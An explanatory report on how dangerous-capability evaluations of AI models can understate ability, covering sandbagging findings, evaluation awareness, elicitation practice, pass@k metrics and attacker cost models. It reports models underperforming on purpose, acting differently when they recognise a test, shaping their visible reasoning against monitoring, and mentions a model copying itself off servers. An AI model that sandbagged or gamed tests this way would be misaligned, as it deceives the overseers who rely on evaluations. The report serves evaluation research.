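Some models have sandbagged in tests that gave them a reason to. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals in the prompt strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. These results show that a leading 2025 model could deliberately underperform to serve a goal, but they don't show how often it would do so without such a goal in the prompt.

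Searches of ordinary evaluations have found much less evidence of sandbagging. UK AISI searched its past test runs across many models and tasks and found no overt signs of it, though it did find some "soft refusals" and some models that recognised they were being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a similar check. Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from tests of whether a helpful-only version could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and 300 from cyber tests. Another model rated each transcript for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the rating model would have caught every case, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts with sandbagging is about 0.6% for the weapons tests and 1% for the cyber tests, and both bounds double if it would have caught only half.

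Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the threshold for helping to make a known weapon but not the higher one for developing new weapons. The 500 transcripts it checked for sandbagging came from tests for the lower threshold, which the model had passed. Checking the tests for the higher threshold would have been more useful, because sandbagging would do the most harm there, where it could keep the model below the threshold.

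People reading transcripts can also miss a motive the model never writes down. The same system card describes a tool that translates a model's internal signals into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, an early version of the model gave a user emotional support over many months. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

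Tools that look inside a model have their own problems. UK AISI tried to detect sandbagging from internal signals in models it had instructed to underperform. The methods deteriorated more than its researchers expected on a larger model and a harder task. Detection also got worse, though unevenly, on models trained to sandbag.

### How often models recognise a test

A model that holds back only on tests must recognise when it is being tested, and models now do this often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. Investigators with access to internal signals reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus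 5.

The pattern extends beyond one developer. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do.

These rates don't measure sandbagging. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit also tested propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, rather than capability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model that recognises a propensity test may act more cooperatively than it would in real use. It can do so without ever hiding an ability on a capability test.

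A study by two OpenAI researchers shows how unpredictable the effect of noticing a test can be. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they compared how six models behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar situations from real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Yet all six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

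Success seemed to depend heavily on what the models thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was 22.8% when they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test matched real cases only approximately, but the result suggests another reason for failure on a dangerous-capability evaluation. An agent may stop early because it mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of restraint, and an evaluator would then underestimate its ability even though the agent had no intention of hiding it.

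Telling a model that it is being tested can also change how it works. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added one line to a task's prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. An attacker might welcome some of those shortcuts, so a test that makes a model avoid them could make it look less dangerous.

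Underperforming may be harder for a model on some tasks than on others. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten awareness of a test generally increased underperformance, but had much less effect when the task was to write code. Some models stated in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then wrote correct programs anyway. This is mildly reassuring for cyber tests, but an agent in the practice shop can fail without writing faulty code if it stops looking.

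### Evidence against sandbagging in a particular failure

Redwood Research names three kinds of evidence that a model is probably not sandbagging. The first is that the model can't work out why or how to sandbag. Redwood Research judged that models at the time were barely at the edge of being able to do this. It is no longer safe to assume that leading models can't, given Apollo Research's results and how often models now recognize that they are being tested, but the assumption may still hold for small models.

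The second piece of evidence that a model isn't holding back is a score that fits the trend from earlier models. A model that was holding back would have to guess what score evaluators expected, because a sudden shortfall would look suspicious. This evidence is weak when scores normally vary a lot from one model to the next.

The third is a normal pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a model regularly finds faulty database queries when it reviews code, but its agent never tests the practice shop's search box. That difference needs an explanation. The model could avoid it by also doing badly at code review, but then the developer would notice a weakness in a skill that customers pay for and would probably train it away.

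Another sign that a model is holding back is a multiple-choice score well below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, random guessing should get about 50 right. It would produce a score of 30 or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so such a score would suggest that the model could identify the correct answers and avoided them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score at or above chance is therefore poor evidence that a model is doing its best. The method doesn't work for tasks that require finding a flag, because an agent without the necessary skills already scores zero.

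An evaluator can also disguise the test. *Playing Dumb* pairs each exam-style biology question with a casual version that an ordinary user might ask. For the practice shop, the evaluator could present the same fault as part of a routine website repair. If the model misses the fault in both versions, sandbagging becomes less likely, unless the model recognised both as tests.

Training on the task gives the most direct evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging and a 90% chance that it lacks the ability. A short round of training on good examples would expose 90% of sandbagging models, and it is too short to teach the ability from scratch. If the model still fails, the probability of sandbagging drops to

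(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

If the training uses poor examples that would expose only half of sandbagging models, the probability of sandbagging drops from 10% to 5.3%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the quality of the training matters. A hundred more failures without training would leave the probability at about 10%, because a sandbagging model and a model that lacks the capability would both be expected to fail.

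If the score rises after training, the evaluator can't be sure that the model had been hiding an ability, since longer training may have taught it something new. For a decision about releasing the model's weights, the difference hardly matters, because an attacker could do the same training. It matters more when the model will work unsupervised inside the developer's own systems, where a model that had the ability all along could use it without further training.

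## What do developers, institutes and rules require today?

Developers usually publish the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Outside readers can't rerun most of these tests, so how much they can learn from a model's reported failure depends on how fully the developer describes its elicitation.

### The state of reporting in 2025

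In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, compared what seven developers had disclosed about their elicitation.

| Developer | Attempts and metrics | Version without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | pass@30 on capture-the-flag tasks, pass@5 on a long virology test | Tested |
| OpenAI | pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks, often pass@1 on AI research, most common of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology | Tested |
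| Google DeepMind and Meta | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported training a model on the dangerous tasks themselves. The comparison covers only what developers disclosed, so a developer with a blank entry may still have done elicitation.

OpenAI's choice of metric for multiple-choice biology questions shows how much the metric can matter. If a model picks the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common of 32 answers will almost always be wrong, but the chance that at least one is right (pass@32) is 99.9%. Random guessing among four options would do just as well on pass@32, so that metric would be useless here. Taking the most common answer is more realistic when a user can't check which answer is correct.

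Some of the 2025 tests have since become too easy. OpenAI's capture-the-flag success rate rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, and OpenAI has retired the test. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a pass@1 of 100% on 35 tasks from Cybench, a public capture-the-flag set. More attempts couldn't have improved that score. The same summary lists default effort and temperature settings for all the cyber benchmarks, with extended thinking off, although the model could use a separate tool to reason between steps. These settings would matter on any test the model failed.

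### How OpenAI counts attempts and tokens

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses several metrics for cyber tests. The table combines the system card's descriptions with scores from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's published results.

| Test | Task | How OpenAI measures success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome | Progress combined over five attempts | 100% |
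| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | pass@1 and pass@4 | 88.0% and 99.2% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws on a restricted remote target | Success rate plotted against output tokens, up to a cap | 42.4% |

On ExploitBench, an agent can earn up to 16 marks for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. If it runs its own code in any of five attempts, it gets full credit. Otherwise, OpenAI counts the different marks earned across all five. An agent that earns marks 1 to 6 in one attempt and marks 1 to 4 and 9 in another gets 7 out of 16. This method can give a higher score than keeping only the best attempt, which would give 6 here, and it shows partial progress that a pass/fail score would miss.

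But Astra's perfect score may partly reflect memory. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, according to noze. Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

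SRE-Bench results show the value of reporting both pass@1 and pass@4. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of programs on a single attempt (pass@1) and 68.7% within four attempts (pass@4). If it had been equally likely to solve every program, its pass@4 would have been 96%, so most of its failures must have come from programs that it nearly always failed. Astra failed 12% of programs on a single attempt but fewer than 1% on all four, so nearly all of its single-attempt failures were due to chance.

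On ExploitGym, OpenAI capped tokens but not running time. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent retrieved the flag and a model-based judge confirmed that it had used the intended flaw.

OpenAI warns that all these results are lower bounds, and that better prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. It doesn't estimate how much, but a later release gives some indication. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes the model as a version of Astra and reports an ExploitGym score of 48.5%, about six points higher than Astra's. OpenAI says the new model also did better on most of the tasks Astra had attempted without refusing, so fewer refusals probably don't explain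 the whole gain. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed the token cap or scaffold between tests.

Astra also attacked a browser and an operating system in long runs supervised by OpenAI's security experts, who could check its work but not give it ideas. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Its first working browser attack took 29 hours, so Astra would have failed under a one-day limit. That version of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

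Irregular tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks. The card reports that Astra solved nine tasks at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts. On a harder set, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. The card's summary omits the number of attempts on those challenges, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the models' success rates.

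### How refusals change biology scores

OpenAI runs four biology tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. It sets a warning threshold for each, based on how well human experts do. Because models often refuse such questions, it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
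|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment raised Astra's score on the practical knowledge test from well below the threshold to above it. Of the 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and six incorrectly, and it refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to the other 16. Excluding those 16, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

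OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it bounds only the effect of refusals. A better prompt or more attempts might also correct some of the six wrong answers.

For its higher threshold, which concerns expert help with new biological threats, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, with refusals removed. This version scored slightly higher than the ordinary Astra at predicting which cells a coronavirus could enter (0.45 against 0.42), but lower at predicting how mutations change a protein (0.35 against 0.40). All these scores were below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.75 and 0.60. Since removing refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score, evaluators should test both versions and keep the better result.

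OpenAI is also retiring a test in which models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The models weren't told that only one was correct, but some versions of the model inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". Astra scored zero with or without its refusal training, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's zero warrants caution because the model is generally stronger than its predecessor.

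### Time limits in AI research tests

OpenAI concluded that Astra falls below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion depends on what the model failed to do, so the limits on these tests matter more here than in cybersecurity, where Astra's successes had already shown it was dangerous.

In the PostTrainBench Lite test, an agent has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model by training it further. The original test allows ten hours. The shorter limit saves money, but to rule out a capability, OpenAI would also need to show that scores stop rising after five hours.

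Another test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, still below the threshold. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether this score is from a single attempt or how it would change with more attempts. If it is from a single attempt, more attempts could raise it considerably, judging by the SRE-Bench results.

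### What Anthropic's cards add

Anthropic (2026) published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and corrected it six days later, changing the token budget stated in one section from one million to unlimited. Such a detail can affect how to interpret a failure, because an agent with an unlimited budget can't have run out of tokens.

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing a helpful-only version on harmful influence campaigns. That version was still far from able to run an operation on its own, while the ordinary version refused the tasks. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version for its 2026 weapons tests, so both leading developers have continued the practice they reported in 2025.

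### Guidance from AISI and the Frontier Model Forum

AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance and run a small pilot. They should also keep development and test tasks separate, check for leaked answers, and report techniques that didn't help as well as those that did. Before accepting a low score, they should fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try all the prompting techniques that might help.

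AISI also wants elicitation experiments to represent different attackers. Some can build a sophisticated scaffold but know little biology, while others know biology but can't afford to run many agents at once, so one score from one agent can't represent both. The protocol treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so evaluators could follow the checklist and still miss something.

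AISI's 2026 research reports success rates across a range of token budgets, but a public summary may give only one figure. Digital Watch, for example, reports only an average pass rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which sets out emerging industry practice for developers, recommends matching elicitation to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. A test simulating a novice might use common tools and known ways around refusals, while one simulating a well-funded group should assume the group can remove the model's safety restrictions.

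The guidance also recommends testing models that rarely refuse requests, possibly after further training on the dangerous skill. It sorts failures much as METR's procedure does. It advises leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. It warns that evaluators can't yet reliably predict a final model's abilities from an earlier checkpoint, a problem OpenAI's tests of o1-preview had already shown.

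The Frontier Model Forum also describes a test that takes fewer resources, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it already considers safe. The evaluator should use the same techniques on both models so that the comparison is fair, but a technique that suited the old model may not suit the new one, as METR found with o1. The Forum advises a separate assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as extended reasoning, even if its scores on ordinary benchmarks look low.

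### Which duties are binding?

Neither the AISI protocol nor the Forum's guidance is law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that come closer to requiring particular tests. Both laws refer to safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can voluntarily sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. The Code requires signatories to give the EU AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria.

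California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer that promises thorough elicitation may therefore take on more legal risk than one whose framework barely mentions it.

### What developers promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, rated the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

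One criterion was whether a developer explained why its elicitation was thorough enough to match what threat actors could do. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no figures. Five developers scored zero.

Other criteria concerned how well evaluations keep up with change. Anthropic scored 100% for saying how often it would repeat its evaluations, both by time and by increases in training compute, but seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less. None scored above 50% for explaining how later improvements, such as better scaffolds, would affect its assessments. Ten scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

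These ratings cover developers' written promises, not the tests they run. A developer could do careful work that its framework doesn't mention, or describe a thorough process and then rush it. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgement. OpenAI's framework scored high, but its Astra card still omits information such as the number of attempts at the Elite challenges.

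### Outdated models in academic papers

Readers may also learn about AI's limits from academic papers. In an audit first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far each tested model was behind the best one available at the time.

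Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the particular models tested.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 746 of the scored papers stated when the tests took place, and their median gap was 3.52 points. For many of the others, the researchers had to estimate the date. If an estimate is too late, the tested model looks further behind than it was. Papers that report the date may also be more careful, or more likely to use current models.

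A language model extracted the information from the papers, and the researchers checked only samples of its work. The audit also doesn't cover dangerous-capability evaluations specifically, but it is relevant to them because someone could cite an old model's failure on a biology task as evidence that current AI can't help with biology.

### Reading a reported failure

To interpret a failure, a reader needs to know which model the evaluators tested, when they tested it, and which settings, tools and prompts they used. The reader also needs to know the number of attempts and the limits on each attempt. The table shows how often academic papers report some of these details. The figures for medical journals come from an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, of 159 papers published in leading journals up to June 2024.

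| Detail | Why it matters for a failure | How often papers give it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer or larger version may succeed | 96.9% in leading medical journals |
| Date of the test | The developer may have changed the model, or a better one may have existed | 18.4% across the five fields, 50.9% in leading medical journals |
| Reasoning switched on or off | The model may have answered without working through the problem | 21.2% of papers on reasoning models |
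| Exact prompt | A poor instruction may explain the failure | 49.1% in leading medical journals |
| Treatment of randomness | One failure may be bad luck | 15.1% in leading medical journals |
| Web access | The agent may have lacked information that an attacker could look up | 6.3% in leading medical journals |

The five-field figures come from papers whose full text the researchers could obtain, and the reasoning figure is based on only 524 of them. Developers' own reporting may be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions, although the index covers much more than evaluations.

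For the practice web shop, a reader learns almost nothing from "the agent did not find the flag". A useful report might specify that a helpful-only version failed in all 60 independent attempts at temperature 1, each limited to 50 million tokens, and that four reached the limit. The reader could then calculate that this agent's success rate is probably below 4.9%, and would know that a larger budget might have changed those four results. If the report also specified that nobody had trained the model on similar tasks, the reader would know not to rely on the 4.9% figure once the model's weights were public.

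## Should a safety decision depend on whether any reasonable agent can succeed?

A developer who has watched one agent fail 60 times in the practice web shop still doesn't know how other people's agents will do once the model is available. The case for asking what any reasonable agent could do runs as follows:

1. After the release, many people will build many different agents on the model.
2. Severe harm may need only one success by one of those agents.
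3. Before the release, the evaluator tries only a few agents.
4. So the failure of the evaluator's agents is weak evidence that the release is safe.

Each premise is true of some models and some harms and false of others.

### From the evaluator's agents to everyone else's

The first premise depends on who gets the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. Such a group will build few hostile agents. A public release lets far more people try to build them, and published or stolen weights also let people train the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when an evaluator's advantage comes from access that attackers lack, the safety argument also depends on nobody stealing the weights.

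Outside work can change a result greatly. In an example cited by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. A new scaffold from a project called Naptime raised the same model's score to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

The third premise seems to follow from arithmetic. Suppose 1% of the agents people might build can reliably do a task. An evaluator who picks three at random has a 97% chance of seeing all three fail, while 500 outside builders have a 99% chance of producing at least one that works.

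But evaluators don't pick agents at random. They may be more skilled than most outsiders, and they can often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that some reasonable agent could do the task. If one could, a casual effort would have a 20% chance of finding it and a thorough effort a 90% chance. After a failure, the evaluator's belief drops to 26% if the effort was casual and to 4% if it was thorough. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for casual tests, but a thorough test can provide strong evidence from only a few agents, as long as they are about as good as the best that outsiders would build.

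### What a success costs

The second premise, that one success may be enough, holds only if the user can recognise a success, each failure takes little time or money, and a failure doesn't prevent further attempts. For some harms, the average success rate matters more than the chance of a single success. For example, a scam that takes $500 from each victim does damage in proportion to the number of victims.

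Cost per success shows whether an attacker can afford the failures. AISI, which credits the idea to Irregular, defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 an attempt costs $200 per success on average. The cost to each attacker varies with luck, but about half would succeed within 14 attempts, or $140, and 95% within 59, or $590.

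Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so someone who wanted that particular flaw should expect to pay closer to $20,000 than to $50. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, someone who would accept any of them would have paid roughly $500 per finding.

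In these runs, Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file so that the agents wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. They started with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. An evaluator who ran one agent a thousand times from the same starting prompt might have found less for the same money.

A larger token budget can raise the success rate and still use more tokens per success. AISI expects the number of tokens per success to be very high at small budgets, to fall as the budget grows, and to rise again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If those rates applied to repeated attempts at a single task, the short attempts would use at most 40 million tokens per success on average. The long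 ones would use at least about 117 million, assuming that every failure uses the full budget. An attacker who can fail without consequences would therefore do better with short attempts, even though the success rate is six times as high with long ones.

### When a failure can end the campaign

Someone attacking a live network can't always fail freely, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failure ends the campaign. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success, P, satisfies

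P = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)P,

because an attacker who fails without ending the campaign is back in the same position as before. Solving for P gives

P = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | P if *p* = 0.5% | P if *p* = 5% | P if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 33% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 9% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 21% | 83% |
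| 100% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts will probably break in eventually if each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign, but will probably be stopped if that chance is 20%. When the two rates are small and equal, the attacker has roughly even odds. A success rate of one in 200 may therefore be alarming against a network that nobody watches but of little concern against one with alert defenders.

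The risk of discovery also changes which agent an attacker should use. At *d* = 20%, the short attempts in AISI's example would have a 21% chance of eventual success and the long ones 68%. The long attempts use more tokens per success but produce fewer failures for defenders to notice. This assumes that a long attempt is no easier to notice than a short one, which may not be true on a real network.

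An attacker with many possible targets has less to fear from discovery. At *p* = 5% and *d* = 20%, someone who wants to break into one particular bank has a 21% chance of getting in. Someone who will settle for any of ten similar web shops, and moves on whenever a shop's owner notices, has a 90% chance of getting into at least one. The 90% figure no longer holds if being noticed leads to an arrest.

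Evaluators rarely measure *d*. The Last Ones has no defenders, a point Crosley (2026) also stresses in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. A completed run therefore does not show how often a failure would have ended a real campaign. To estimate that, an evaluator would need to add people or software that can detect the agent and shut it out, then count how many failures led to the agent being shut out.

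### Software flaws and laboratory work

Searching for flaws in software nearly meets all three conditions. Carlini and colleagues ran each agent in a container with no internet connection, next to a copy of the program under attack. An attacker who does the same can fail thousands of times without the program's users noticing. A standard tool called Address Sanitizer detects memory errors automatically, so the agent can check whether it has found one. Anthropic used the tool with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 flaws it reported in the Firefox browser were real.

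Recognising a useful flaw is harder than recognising a real one. Carlini and colleagues had another copy of Mythos Preview filter out trivial reports, then sent the most serious reports to professional reviewers. One flaw they found in the video software FFmpeg was real but would probably have been difficult to exploit. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model's findings in the security company Tenable's own tests were noisy and needed heavy checking. An attacker who pays $500 per finding may therefore spend much more on sorting the findings. Someone who only needs a working exploit can avoid part of that expense by having the agent try each finding on a copy of the target.

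The attacker still has to use the exploit against a live system, where a failure may be noticed. But by then the attacker has rehearsed the attack, so *p* may be far higher than it was during the search.

Laboratory work is different because each attempt can take weeks. Suppose 5% of a model's protocols for a dangerous procedure would work, and testing each one takes three weeks. Someone testing them one at a time would need an average of 20 tries, or 60 weeks. With six weeks available, they could make two tries and would have about a 10% chance of success. A pass@30 score on this task would estimate the chance of success for someone with 90 weeks. These numbers are invented, but any test that takes weeks limits the number of tries in the same way.

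A failed experiment may also be hard to interpret, because a sound protocol can fail if the person's technique is poor. Testing many protocols at once saves time but needs more equipment and materials, which may attract attention. But a model that can explain why an experiment failed makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Some plans allow no retries. Suppose an agent has to cross ten monitored machines without setting off an alarm and has a 90% chance at each. Its chance of crossing all ten is 35%, which is pass^10 for a single crossing. Pass@10 is almost 100% and would be the wrong measure. A model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers may also get no retries if the developer would shut it down after the first failure.

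A plan that fails if any step fails can still be worth trying more than once. If five groups independently attempt the ten crossings, the chance that at least one group completes them all is 88%. An evaluator may therefore need pass^k to account for the steps within a plan and pass@k to account for the number of groups that might try it.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents that companies deploy. In its example, an agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only about a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3), so a company that looks only at pass@3 might trust the agent too much. Both figures follow from a single-attempt success rate of 70%, since 1 − 0.3³ is 97.3% and 0.7³ is 34.3%.

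The criticism is right for a company that uses the agent to issue refunds, because it loses money or a customer's trust with each mistake. But a thief who uses the same agent to break into the company may lose only $10 when it fails. Wattamwar and colleagues accept that pass@k is useful for finding a model's peak capability. Their objection is about whether an agent will do a job reliably for its owner, which dangerous-capability evaluations usually don't measure.

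### What counts as a reasonable agent?

Asking whether any agent could succeed is pointless unless the question limits which agents count. A program that submits random strings would eventually produce the flag in the practice shop, so the answer would be yes even for a model that knows nothing about security. A program with the flag written into its prompt would succeed at once. If the question excludes such tricks but sets no other limit, nobody can show that the answer is no, because nobody can try every agent. There are four main proposals for setting a limit.

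| Proposal | When the evaluator can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Match the attackers | The evaluator's skill and resources are at least equal to those of the people in the threat model | Some attackers' abilities are secret or too great to match |
| No easy improvement | The evaluator knows of no easy way to raise the score a lot | A less skilled evaluator stops sooner |
| Level results | A larger budget no longer raises the success rate | The curve may keep rising, or level off because of the scaffold |
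| Safety margin | The score is below the dangerous level by a chosen amount | Nobody knows how large the margin should be |

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, count elicitation as inadequate if it falls short of what the attacker in question could foreseeably do. They give a novice or a junior criminal up to $1,000 and several weeks, a moderately resourced state up to $10 million over several months for an operation, and a well-resourced state up to $1 billion over years.

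At $10 an attempt, a novice with $1,000 can make 100 attempts, which gives an agent with a 5% success rate a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who only matches that spending can't rule out success. By the earlier calculation, the evaluator needs about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker can make to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is at most 10%. That means about 2,800 attempts, or $28,000, for the novice, and more than $280 million for a state with $10 million.

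There may also be many novices. A thousand people with $1,000 each can pay for 100,000 attempts, and one person may think of a scaffold that the others miss. Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by comparing the evaluator's team with the likely pool of attackers rather than with a single attacker.

States are a harder case because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, the abilities of their specialists are classified, so an evaluator can't tell what standard to match. They add that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to use its own people than to spend months improving an AI agent. Matching that standard is therefore less urgent while the model is no better than those people, unless the model would let them attack on a much larger scale or at much lower cost.

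METR wants to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without making the evaluator do all of it, so it asks the evaluator to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Goemans and colleagues set a similar standard when considering the most capable attackers. They say evaluators should keep refining prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no spurious failures and get diminishing returns, and ideally until no known method would predictably bring a large gain.

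This standard doesn't require guessing about the attackers. But an evaluator who had never thought of Naptime's scaffold could honestly have declared that 5% was close to the limit. Asking a second team to try, as METR suggests, would reduce that risk. METR also recommends later comparing evaluators' projections with the performance agents actually reached. Over several models, that would show which evaluators tend to stop too early.

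An evaluator who waits for the curve to flatten may wait a long time, as AISI's cyber results suggest. Attackers would also have to pay for the extra tokens, so a more practical limit is the most that the people in the threat model would spend on one attempt. That amount can be well above the budget with the lowest cost per success, because an attacker who needs one particular target may accept a higher cost.

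Goemans and colleagues propose a safety margin, which means setting the danger threshold low enough that some improvement after release wouldn't make the model dangerous. Suppose a 50% success rate would be dangerous and the evaluator expects attackers to use ten times as many tokens. In AISI's example, success rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles, so a tenfold increase would add about 18 points. The evaluator should then treat a measured score of 32% or higher as dangerous. A jump like the one from 5% to 71% would be more than three times that margin. METR asks evaluators to declare that any margin they use is sufficient, and it has outlined research that could help determine the margin's size.

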